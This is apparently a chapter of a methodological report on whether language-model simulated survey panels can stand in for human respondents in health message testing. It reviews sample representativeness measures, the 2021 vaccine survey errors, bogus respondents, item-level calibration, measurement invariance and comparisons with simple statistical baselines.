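The method was tested on 57 surveys, each about a different product idea, with 9,300 respondents in total. It brought GPT-4o's spread of ratings closer to the human one, scoring 0.88 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.26 for direct ratings. But the method turns even a single reply into a spread of ratings, as the table shows, so a realistic spread is not evidence that the simulated consumers disagree with one another the way real ones do.

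The study's best-known result is that the method reaches 90% of human test-retest reliability. The researchers correlated the products' average ratings in the simulated and human surveys, which gave 0.72 for GPT-4o. To estimate how well a second human panel would agree with the first, they repeatedly split each survey's respondents in half and correlated the two halves. The 90% is the simulated panel's correlation as a share of the correlation between the halves, not the share of answers it got right.

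As in the earlier example with 24 raters, a perfect model would exceed the correlation between human panels, which Maier and colleagues call the maximum attainable. If human panels correlate at about 0.8, as the published figures suggest, a perfect model would score roughly 110% of that maximum.

Direct ratings reached about 80% on this measure, despite the bunching on 3, because the occasional 2s and 4s went to the right products. Personas made a bigger difference. Without demographic facts, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nearly everything a 4 or 5. These ratings matched the human spread even better (0.91), but the score for telling products apart fell from 92% to 50%. This seems to conflict with what Taday Morocho and colleagues found, but the two teams tested different things, and a persona can help a model tell products apart without helping it predict what a particular person thinks.

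Maier and colleagues all work for Colgate-Palmolive or the consultancy PyMC Labs, which developed the method together, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They also adjusted the anchor sentences by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the anchors might do worse on others. This is a real concern because *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found that anchors in everyday language produced the correct rating 29 percentage points more often than anchors in formal language. Maier and colleagues got 82% with new anchors on a second question, about the product's relevance.

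They suggest that the method works for oral care products because people discuss them at length online, and they don't expect it to work where such material is scarce. Flu vaccination is probably discussed enough, but a vaccine that nobody has yet received is not.

### Repeating and combining

Models generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Averaging several answers per persona makes the result steadier, but it doesn't restore the variety of real people. When Suchecki and Florès repeated their prompts, the variation in the model's answers was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the persona couldn't explain. Adding more simulated respondents doesn't restore that variety either, because they come from the same model.

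The researcher then uses the answers to calculate averages and treatment effects, as with a human panel, weighting them if the personas don't match the population.

### Memorized results and changing models

A model may also get a test right because the results were in its training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of this in two experiments on the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is preselected. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one. The Illinois campaign would also be a poor test, because in 2021 the state published advice to emphasize effectiveness. A model trained on those pages could put "Effective" first without being able to judge a new message. Ahnert and colleagues reduced this risk by including the 2025 German election, which took place after the training data for most of their models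 ended.

A model that passes a fair test may later change, because companies that offer models over the internet can alter them without changing the name, and customers may not notice. Tigre and Souto therefore limit any check to one model version, prompt, type of question, population and time. A newer version doesn't necessarily imitate people better. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 demographic personas, its answers were only 70% as spread out as people's. The older GPT-4o hardly had this problem. An agency can prevent unannounced changes by running an open model from its own stored copy, but then it can't use the strongest models, which are available only from their makers.

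## Testing whether the sample represents the population

Pollsters have several tests for whether they surveyed the wrong people, a concern that long predates simulated respondents. A sample is representative if its results match those of the population it stands for. Researchers rarely know the population's true results, so they mostly check the stages at which a sample can go wrong.

Coverage is the share of the population that a survey could reach. When the US Census Bureau ran a survey by text message and email in 2021, it had a phone number or email address for only about 81% of the households on its list. Surveys usually lose far more people to nonresponse. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) reports on three American probability panels that recruit from a postal list covering more than 90% of the population. Their response rates were 1.4%, 3% and 7%,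 counting everyone who declined to join, dropped out or skipped the survey as nonrespondents. Weighting can then correct the mix of ages, races or education levels. The last check compares the weighted answers with a benchmark, an official figure that is close to the truth, such as the number of vaccine doses given.

### The R-indicator

A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't, and raising it can make a sample less representative. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) describes a Dutch survey in which 15.0% of the people invited had a parent born abroad, according to official registers. After one month, 47.2% had responded, and 12.9% of the respondents had a parent born abroad. A second month of interviewing raised the response rate to 59.7% but lowered that share to 12.5%, because it mostly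 brought in more of the people who were already overrepresented.

Schouten and his co-authors therefore proposed measuring how evenly people respond. Suppose each person has some probability of answering the survey, and let S be the standard deviation of these probabilities across the population. The R-indicator is

R = 1 − 2S.

If everyone is equally likely to respond, S is 0 and R is 1. If half the population always responds and the other half never does, S is 0.5 and R is 0. If half responds with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.6, the average probability is 0.4 and everyone is 0.2 away from it, so S is 0.2 and R is 0.6.

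The indicator can also be used to calculate the largest possible bias in a survey average, which is S times the standard deviation of the answers, divided by the average response probability. For a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the limit in this example is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. The bias reaches this limit if everyone in the more responsive half would answer yes and everyone in the other half would answer no, because 75% of respondents would then say yes, compared with 50% of the population.

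Researchers have to estimate each person's response probability from facts they have about both respondents and nonrespondents, such as age, region and ethnic background. Two women who match on all of these get the same estimate, even if one trusts health authorities and likes surveys and the other does neither. If such trust also affects who gets vaccinated, R can be close to 1 while the survey's vaccination figure is badly wrong. R also tends to be too high for small samples, because they contain too little data to reveal differences in response. Schouten and colleagues say that R should always be reported with a list of the facts used to calculate it.

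### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for the error itself. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a population of N people, of whom n answer. Let Y be a person's answer, and let I be 1 for people who responded and 0 for everyone else. The average of I over the population is f = n/N, the share of the population in the sample. The sample average is then the population average of I × Y divided by f, because the people with I = 0 drop out of the sum. Subtracting the true average gives

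error = [average(I × Y) − f × average(Y)] / f.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of I and Y, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Since I is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The three factors are how strongly responding goes together with the answer, how small a part of the population responded, and how much people differ. The derivation uses no assumption about how the sample came about, though it does take for granted that people's recorded answers are true.

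If a survey reaches 250,000 of 255 million adults with a question that divides the population evenly, f is about 0.00098, √((1 − f)/f) is about 31.9, and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 31.9 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. A simple random sample of 10 people has a standard error of 0.5/√10, which is also about 16 points, so by this measure the 250,000 responses are about as accurate as 10 randomly sampled ones.

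The result is surprising partly because of how correlations are scaled. When hardly anyone responds, even a large difference in response rates produces a tiny correlation. In this example, 13 in 10,000 people who would answer yes take the survey, compared with 7 in 10,000 who would answer no. The first group is about twice as likely to respond, so an error of 16 points is unsurprising. Random selection keeps the correlation to around 1/√N, here 0.00006, which is why small random samples work so well.

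Collecting more responses doesn't necessarily reduce the error. If the survey doubled its invitations and the two groups kept responding at their current rates, the sample would still contain about two yes answers for every no, and the error would still be 16 points. Researchers also can't calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded, so they need to get the true answer from another source.

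### The vaccine surveys of 2021

COVID-19 vaccination was a rare case in which survey estimates could be checked against an official count, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran one, recruiting respondents through Facebook. The Census Bureau ran another, the Household Pulse. The third was a small Axios and Ipsos poll that used a probability panel, which lent tablets and internet access to members who had none. All three asked adults whether they had received a vaccine dose.

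| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | about 9 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | about 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | about 140 |

The last column calculates effective sample size as (σ/error)², with σ = 0.5, to check the published figures. The result for the Facebook survey agrees with Bradley and colleagues' estimate of less than 10 in April. The survey's 17-point error also implies a correlation of about 0.01, so the earlier example was realistic. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, but this covers only sampling noise, and the bias was about 70 times larger.

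Weighting didn't solve the problem. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and only 21% of its weighted sample had no more than a high school education, compared with 39% of adults. That explains some of its error. But the Household Pulse did weight by education and race, matched the population on both, and was still 14 points off. Vaccinated people must have been more likely to respond even within these groups. How a survey recruits its panel seems to matter more than weighting. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, the main variables the Facebook survey used according to its public description, and the wave's error rose by only one point.

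Surveys in Germany and India were also inaccurate. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, 34 German estimates of the vaccination rate had a median error of 9.8 percentage points, and most were too high. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points in an Indian survey with about 25,000 responses and 14 points in one with about 2,700.

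The people who ran the Facebook survey objected that they had designed it to follow trends and compare places, not to measure the national vaccination rate. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, showed that by early May the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate agreed well with the CDC's (a rank correlation of about 0.8). They calculated that even in late March, when the states' rates were so close that they were hard to rank, a random sample would have needed almost 4,000 people to rank them as accurately. They also pointed out that Meng's ρ includes other kinds of error, such as people misreporting whether they are vaccinated.

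This objection matters for message testing because a constant error cancels out when researchers rank states or estimate a treatment effect. But the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A biased sample can give good comparisons, but researchers have to check that it does.

### Benchmarks and bogus respondents

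Vaccination is only one outcome, and a panel could be accurate on others. Pew researchers Mercer and Lau compared six samples of about 5,000 American adults each with 28 official benchmarks on subjects such as voting, health and work. They used three samples from probability panels and three from opt-in sources, and weighted all six the same way.

| Average error (percentage points) | Probability panels | Opt-in samples |
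|---|---|---|
| All adults, 28 benchmarks | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Ages 18–29, 25 benchmarks | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Hispanic adults, 25 benchmarks | 3.6 | 10.8 |

The probability panel with the 1.4% response rate was the most accurate of the six, further evidence that response rates are a poor guide to accuracy. But all three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who take part in civic life also take part in surveys. Such people may also be more receptive than average to a message from a health department.

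The opt-in samples erred on some health questions, overstating the share of adults with a food allergy by 6 points and understating the share who had never vaped by 12. Mercer and Lau attribute much of this to bogus respondents, who want the reward and say yes to almost anything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% in the probability panels. Many bogus respondents also seem to lie about their age and ethnicity, which would explain the errors for young and Hispanic adults. Weighting can't correct for this, since it relies on the same false answers.

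Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways to remove bogus respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 people, taken just after the 2024 election. The first used trap questions, such as whether respondents had visited the International Space Station, and 10% said they had. The second used a commercial prescreening service that checked for careless answers and suspicious devices. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter file.

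| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of answers listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Trap questions and prescreening improved the data. Matching made it worse, because careful respondents often refused to give their name and address, while many bogus ones supplied details that matched. In the last row, the unscreened sample came closest to the actual result, a Trump win by about 2 points, because two errors partly canceled. Genuine respondents leaned too far toward Harris, and bogus ones tended to claim that they had voted for the winner.

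Errors in a human panel can mislead anyone who uses it to judge a model. A model could match an opt-in panel's overall result when that result was right only by accident, or differ from the panel's figures for young adults because the panel was wrong about them.

### Applying the tests to a simulated panel

A simulated panel passes most of these tests regardless of how it answers the survey questions. The researcher can copy the personas from census records, so the panel can include anyone in those records. Every persona answers, so every response probability is 1, which gives S = 0 and R = 1. If the panel has too few older men, the researcher adds some. These results don't depend on the language model, since a program that picked its answers at random would have the same R-indicator and demographic balance.

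Demographic balance is useful evidence that a human sample represents the population because the people in it give their own answers. If a 34-year-old woman responds, her answer is a real opinion, though she may differ from the women her age who didn't respond. When a language model answers as a 34-year-old woman, its answer may not resemble anyone's. Matching a panel of these personas to the census ensures that each demographic group has the right share of answers, but doesn't show that the answers resemble those of real people.

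Meng's identity doesn't apply to simulated respondents either, because it concerns who responds and assumes that the answers are true. A survey that recorded a true answer from all 255 million adults would have f = 1 and no error, but a simulation of all 255 million could still give the wrong result.

A different formula describes the simulated panel. For each background B, such as being a 34-year-old woman with a high school education, take the model's average answer minus the average among real people. Then average these differences across all backgrounds, in proportion to their share of the population. The result is the panel's bias, b. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of σ and there are m of them, drawn independently, then

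average squared error = b² + σ²/m.

Only the second term depends on the number of simulated respondents. The table illustrates this for a yes-or-no question with σ = 0.5 and a hypothetical bias of 6 percentage points.

| Simulated respondents | Sampling noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 6.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |
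| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 6.0 points |

However large this panel becomes, it is no more accurate than a random sample of about 70 people, which has a standard error of 6 points (0.5/√70). The Facebook survey also had a minimum error that a larger sample could not reduce, and it was much higher. But pollsters can reduce the bias of a human survey, for example by recruiting by mail and lending people tablets. With a simulated panel, researchers can only change the model, the prompt or the personas, and then compare the answers with real ones again.

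### Verasight's tests

The company Verasight has published several tests of simulated respondents. It sells surveys of its own human panel, so it benefits if the simulations do badly, and in two of the tests below its panel also supplied the answers treated as correct. But it describes its methods in detail and reports where the simulations worked.

Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, come closest to separating errors in the answers from errors in the sample. They wrote a persona for each of 2,000 people who had taken a Verasight survey, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer the same questions. The two samples had identical demographics, so differences in who was sampled can't explain any of the error. Over 52 questions, the simulated percentage for each answer option was off by 14.5 points on average. The average error was smallest for questions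 on politics, at 12.1 points, and largest for health care, at 23.4.

The health care figure should worry a health agency, but it may overstate the problem. One of the questions with the worst results was about people's own experience of inadequate medical care, which can't be inferred from a persona. The published prompt also introduced the questions as part of "a political survey", including one about which animals the respondent could beat in a fight. A better prompt might have improved the answers about health.

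Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, then tried to build the best simulated panel they could. They based 1,000 personas on adult citizens drawn from census records. Those records contain no political data, so they used statistical models based on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to assign each persona a party, an ideology and a past vote. GPT-5.4 gave a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions, and the researchers weighted the results to census totals and to the political makeup of their human panel.

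The average error was 6.6 points. In a separate comparison, going from 500 to 5,000 personas reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as the formula predicts when almost all the error is bias. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude also made no real difference, which suggests that the two models share many biases. Some of the error came from the personas, whose assigned political traits were already off by 3.6 points on average.

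Accuracy varied greatly from question to question:

| Question | Average error |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress to vote for | 1.8 points |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 points |
| Government health insurance for everyone | 6.5 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Choices about the federal budget | 11.0 points |
| How much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela | 12.8 points |

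The first two errors are close to the sampling error in a real poll of 1,000 people. Pollsters ask these questions constantly, the results are widely available online, and party loyalty predicts most people's answers. The strike on Venezuela, however, took place after the model's training data ended. A simulated panel's accuracy therefore depends on the question, and a test on familiar questions can't establish how accurate it will be on unfamiliar ones. A draft health message is new, although the model may know a lot about its subject.

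The errors were larger within parties than overall, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split, but in opposite directions, so much of the error canceled out in the overall figure. Errors for racial and age groups were mostly between 7 and 10 points. Morris and colleagues note that this pattern differs from ordinary polls, where figures for small groups are the least certain. Party groups are large, so the usual warning about small subsamples would not have alerted readers to these errors.

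These two studies compared a model with Verasight's own surveys. Election results are a benchmark that no pollster controls, and the results of a future election can't be in a model's training data. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, by the same Verasight team, used a newer model, GPT-6-sol, to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states. The team fixed the forecasts five weeks before the vote and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

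| | Simulated panel | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners named correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The human polls were slightly more accurate than the simulation, and both leaned the same way. After removing each method's average lean, the typical error is about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, so part of the simulation's disadvantage was a shift shared by all the races. With only 14 races, a gap of this size could easily be chance. The simulation got the direction of most differences between groups right but made them too small. It was least accurate for young people, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024. A campaign trying to reach undecided people would need the model to be accurate for groups like these.

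### What a benchmark can show about messages

Of these tests, only comparison with official figures uses the panel's answers, so it is the only one worth applying to a simulated panel. The figures must be newer than the model's training data, or the model may have memorized them. Even then, they measure what people do or think when nobody has shown them a message, so they can't show whether the model predicts treatment effects correctly.

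A large simulated sample can also mislead an agency that compares messages. With about 420 people per message, Illinois had a margin of error of roughly 7 points on each effect. Simulating 50,000 people per message cuts the calculated margin to 0.6 points. If the model's training makes it rate any message that mentions doctors 2 points too high, that message will appear to beat an equally effective one that doesn't, with a p-value near zero. The model would produce the same difference every time, but people in Illinois may not share that preference.

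## Testing whether answers to each question match

A demographically balanced panel can still give unrealistic answers, so the direct check is to ask people and the model the same question and compare their answers. Agreement between the two distributions of answers on each question is called item-level calibration. It is easily confused with calibration weighting, which is another term for weighting and can't supply an answer, such as "strongly dislike", that no simulated respondent picked.

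### Four measures on one example

Suppose people and a model rate a draft message from 1 (strongly dislike) to 5 (strongly like), with these invented results:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 10% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 3.65 |
| Model | 0% | 0% | 45% | 45% | 10% | 3.65 |
| Difference (points) | −5 | −10 | +20 | +10 | −15 | 0 |

The **mean error** is the model's average minus the human average. Here it is zero, so an agency that compared only averages would find no error in the model.

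The **total variation distance** is the share of answers that would have to change for the two spreads to match. It is half the sum of the differences without their signs, because that sum includes each changed answer twice, once under the old option and once under the new one. This gives (5 + 10 + 20 + 10 + 15)/2 = 30 points, or 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Total variation ignores how far apart the options are. Moving 10% of the answers from 4 to 5 gives a distance of 0.10, and so does moving them from 4 to 1. The **Wasserstein distance**, or earth mover's distance, also counts how far the answers have to move. On an ordered scale, it is the sum of the absolute gaps between the cumulative shares. The shares of people answering at or below 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 5, 15, 40 and 75%, and the model's are 0, 0, 45 and 90%. The gaps are 5, 15, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 0.40. The model's answers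 would have to move by an average of 0.40 scale points to match people's.

The **variance ratio** is the variance of the model's answers divided by the variance of the human answers. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1.23 for the people and 0.43 for the model, so the ratio is 0.35. A ratio below 1 means the simulated respondents are too much alike. Some studies instead report the ratio of standard deviations, which is the square root of the variance ratio. Here it is 0.59, which makes the same problem look milder. A ratio of 1 does not prove a match, since a model that gave the human answers with likes and dislikes swapped would also score 1.

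Sampling error inflates the two distances because they can't be negative. With the human shares in the table, a model that matched the population exactly would still score about 0.07 on total variation against a panel of 100 people, and about 0.15 against a panel of 24. Two human panels of 100 would differ by about 0.10. A distance of 0.30 is well above this noise, but 0.12 might not be.

### What a missing low end hides

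In the example, 15% of people dislike the message, but no simulated respondent does. Agencies test messages partly to find the ones that put people off, as "Science" apparently did in Illinois. Suppose people's answers to a second draft match the model's row, with nobody disliking it. If the model predicts that row for both drafts, the agency has no reason to prefer the second, even though 15% of people will dislike the first. The simulation includes no such people, so the agency can't use it to find out whether they already opposed vaccination or were undecided until they read the message.

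If the question had been about willingness to get vaccinated, the narrow spread would also have made the movable middle look too large, with 90% of the simulated respondents in it compared with 70% of the people.

Plans for a later human trial also become unreliable. The number of people a trial needs is proportional to the variance of their answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 points, a trial needs about 480 people per group with the human variance in the example, but with the model's variance the estimate would be about 170. An agency that relied on the model would recruit about a third of the people it needed and probably miss the effect.

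### How narrow the answers are in practice

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) documented the problem in ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date. They gave it the profiles of 7,530 people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it rate groups such as Muslims, Christians and the political parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its average ratings were fairly close to the human ones and put the groups in much the same order.

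The model's answers varied much too little. For the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one, the standard deviation was 16.1 in the simulation and 31.4 among people, a variance ratio of about 0.26. The model's answers also exaggerated how much this gap had grown since 2012. A researcher using them would have calculated that 16 respondents were enough to detect the growth, compared with 129 using the human data.

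Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how ratings varied with traits such as age and education, and 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the two datasets. In about a third of those cases, the simulated relationship ran in the opposite direction. The results also changed when they ran a simpler version of the prompt in April and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. On average, a rating of 20 in April corresponded to about 34 in July.

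Newer models still give answers that are too similar to one another. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. The models received up to 11 facts, such as age, role and sector, about each of 100 of these employees. For the median model, the ratio of standard deviations was 0.55 on questions about job performance and 0.47 on questions about engagement. Squaring these gives variance ratios of about 0.30 and 0.22, both lower than in the invented example.

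The prompt had already told the models to use the whole scale. Adding an instruction to avoid biased answering didn't close the gap, and neither did showing the models examples of real people's answers. The test used Lithuanian questions about work, so the exact ratios may not apply to health messages in English. But the narrowing appeared across models from many companies, so it is unlikely to be specific to one product.

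A Korean study shows how a missing low end can lead to a wrong decision. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to simulate a national survey of digital skills that 6,245 adults had answered. They gave the model 1,300 personas that matched the population on age, education, region and sex. Fourteen questions asked whether people could do tasks without help, such as sending a file, with four answer options from "not at all" to "very much".

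| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Not at all", computer questions | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| "Not at all", mobile questions | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| "Not at all" to all seven computer questions | 14.2% of people | 0% of personas |

A developer with only the simulated answers would have merged the two lowest options, since hardly anyone seemed to need both, and added harder computer tasks. The human answers supported keeping all four options and adding easier tasks as well.

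The personas lacked information about computer use, but that explains only part of the failure. Song and Hong added facts about devices and internet use taken from real people with matching demographics. For the 25 personas described as not having used the internet in the past month, the model answered "not at all" to only 17% of the computer questions and chose the second-lowest option for 75%. Among 374 real people in the same situation, 78% of the answers were "not at all". Twenty-five personas are a small sample, but if the model softened answers to a vaccine survey in a similar way, firm refusers would appear "somewhat unlikely" to get the vaccine and be counted as part of the movable middle.

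### Whether the answers measure the same thing

Many message tests average the answers to several questions into one score, as the three-question scale for vaping ads does. Researchers usually check such a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer its questions. Song and Hong's simulated answers passed easily, with an alpha of about 0.94 on both sets of questions, compared with 0.97 and 0.94 for people. Alpha depends on the ratio of the individual questions' variance to the total score's variance. Both variances were smaller in the simulated answers by roughly the same proportion, so alpha barely changed even though the lowest answers had disappeared.

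A more informative property is measurement invariance, which means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. The groups can be men and women, or people and simulated respondents. The usual model for each question is

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The trait is whatever the questions are supposed to measure, such as how strongly an ad discourages a teenager from vaping. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from the way answers to different questions rise and fall together. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the answer expected when the trait is zero. The error covers everything else. Here are three invented sets of values for one question:

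| | Intercept | Loading | Answer at trait 3 | Answer at trait 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Model A | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 2.2 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Researchers check invariance at three levels, each stricter than the one before.

- **Same structure (configural invariance).** The same questions go together in both groups. Suppose that "this ad makes me worry" goes with the other questions about vaping among people, but with questions about the quality of the ad in the model. The score then combines different things in the two groups, and as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains, nobody can compare scores on the scale.
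- **Same loadings (metric invariance).** A change in the trait moves the answers equally in both groups. If this fails, as in Model B, researchers can't conclude that a larger change in the answers reflects a larger change in the trait, or compare the strength of relationships between traits.
- **Same intercepts (scalar invariance).** People and simulated respondents with the same trait give the same answer on average. If this fails, as in Model A, researchers can't compare averages. A simulated 4.0 may mean the same as a human 3.4.

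A wrong intercept is a constant error, so it cancels out of the treatment effect as long as the message doesn't change it. Model A gets every average wrong but correctly predicts how much the answer changes when the trait changes. Model B matches the human average when the trait is 3 but produces only half the effect. An agency interested in treatment effects should therefore worry more about unequal loadings than about unequal intercepts. Equal loadings aren't enough, though, because the model must also predict how much the message changes the trait.

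Researchers test each level by fitting the equation to both groups, forcing the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal, and checking how much worse the equation fits after each step. Under a common rule, they accept equality if CFI, a fit index that runs from 0 to 1, falls by no more than 0.010. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses this rule but notes that researchers disagree about the best indices and limits, so a narrow pass or failure is weak evidence.

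Differential item functioning means that members of two groups with the same level of the trait being measured tend to answer a particular question differently. A raw difference in answers isn't enough to establish it. If simulated teenagers score half a point higher than real ones on all three questions about an ad, the model may have given them a higher level of the trait. If they score higher only on "this ad makes me worry", that question probably works differently for the model.

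Song and Hong found a difference of this kind. People rated scanning for malware as the hardest task, and the model exaggerated its difficulty by 1.8 logits relative to the other questions. A logit is a unit of log odds, so at the same skill level, the model's odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring answers were about one-sixth of people's (e^1.8 ≈ 6). A message test could go wrong in the same way if a model reacted too strongly to one word, such as "worry", and the agency kept or dropped a draft because of that question.

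*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) tested all three levels. In four preregistered studies with about 300 participants each, the researchers compared people's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which received only an age, gender and ethnicity. Two studies used existing scales. The other two used new scales, which the researchers developed on simulated answers and then tested on people. Structure and loadings matched closely enough to pass in all four studies, but intercepts passed only for the two new scales. The model's averages on the existing scales were therefore not comparable with human averages.

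The spread of scores also differed markedly between the model and people. This may be partly because Cipriani and colleagues averaged the answers to three versions of each prompt, which removes some random variation. Still, their results show that a model can pass the tests of structure and loadings while getting the spread of scores wrong.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects these tests for language models altogether, arguing that human groups from different cultures often fail them too, so a failure is no evidence that a model lacks ability. This is a good objection to using invariance to measure how humanlike a model is. But an agency that replaces people's scores with simulated ones needs the two to be comparable, and a failure rules out the comparison whether the groups are two countries or a panel and a model. The tests also need a lot of data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė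 tried a check of this kind and dropped it because their equations did not reliably reach a solution with so few respondents.

### Whether the model beats a cheap baseline

A distance or an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a much simpler method would do. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four language models with a demographic lookup table. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The table predicts that a person will give the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The researchers built it from half of the respondents in two large surveys and tested it on the other half.

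| Exact answers predicted correctly | US attitudes, 10 questions | Values in 63 countries, 16 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Worst result from any model | 49.6% | 17.0% |

A logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting which category someone falls into, reached 62.2% on the American questions. The language models added nothing to what could be predicted about an individual's answer from demographics alone, even when they were given partial credit for near misses.

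The same models did much better on the overall spread of answers. Chen and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for spreads with no overlap. On the American questions, the models scored between 0.011 and 0.023 when asked for the probability of each answer, and between 0.056 and 0.090 when asked for a single answer. A company could truthfully advertise these scores without mentioning that the models failed on individuals. Weighting can't explain the models' errors, since applying the surveys' official weights changed the human spread by no more than 0.0003 on average.

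The order of the answer options mattered here too. When Chen and colleagues reversed it for the American questions, Sonnet changed 9.8% of its answers and Haiku 10.8%. Running the same prompt again changed 1.1% of Sonnet's answers and 2.6% of Haiku's. A test of item-level calibration should therefore include several option orders, since a good match in one order may not hold in another.

Miranda and Balbi (2025), in *Simulating Public Opinion*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They used 25 facts about each respondent to the 2020 American National Election Studies, including political and moral views, to predict answers on ten topics. Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 12B, and they repeated the work with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. For comparison, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on two-thirds of the respondents and tested it on the rest.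 The language models had no training on the survey. The forest generally predicted individuals' answers as well as Gemma or better, but Gemma came closer to the overall spread of answers on six of the ten topics.

That advantage is partly due to how the researchers used the forest. It predicted each person's most likely answer, and adding up those answers doesn't reproduce the distribution of answers in a population. If 60% of a group supports a policy and nothing in the data distinguishes the supporters, the most likely answer for every member is support, so the predicted figure is 100%. Miranda and Balbi did not include an even simpler baseline that would have avoided this problem, which is to use the share of each answer among the training respondents as the prediction for the rest. The two sets of shares should almost exactly match, because the researchers had divided one sample.

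Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose a stronger baseline, a Gaussian copula, which generates artificial respondents whose answers have about the same spread on each question and the same correlations between questions as a real sample. They fitted it to the 163 employees the language models were not imitating. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the spread of answers, the relationships between questions and the differences between groups.

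| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Real answers of the 100 employees | 0.89 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| MiniMax-M3, the best of the 37 language models | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.61 |
| Average of all the language models' answers | 0.56 |

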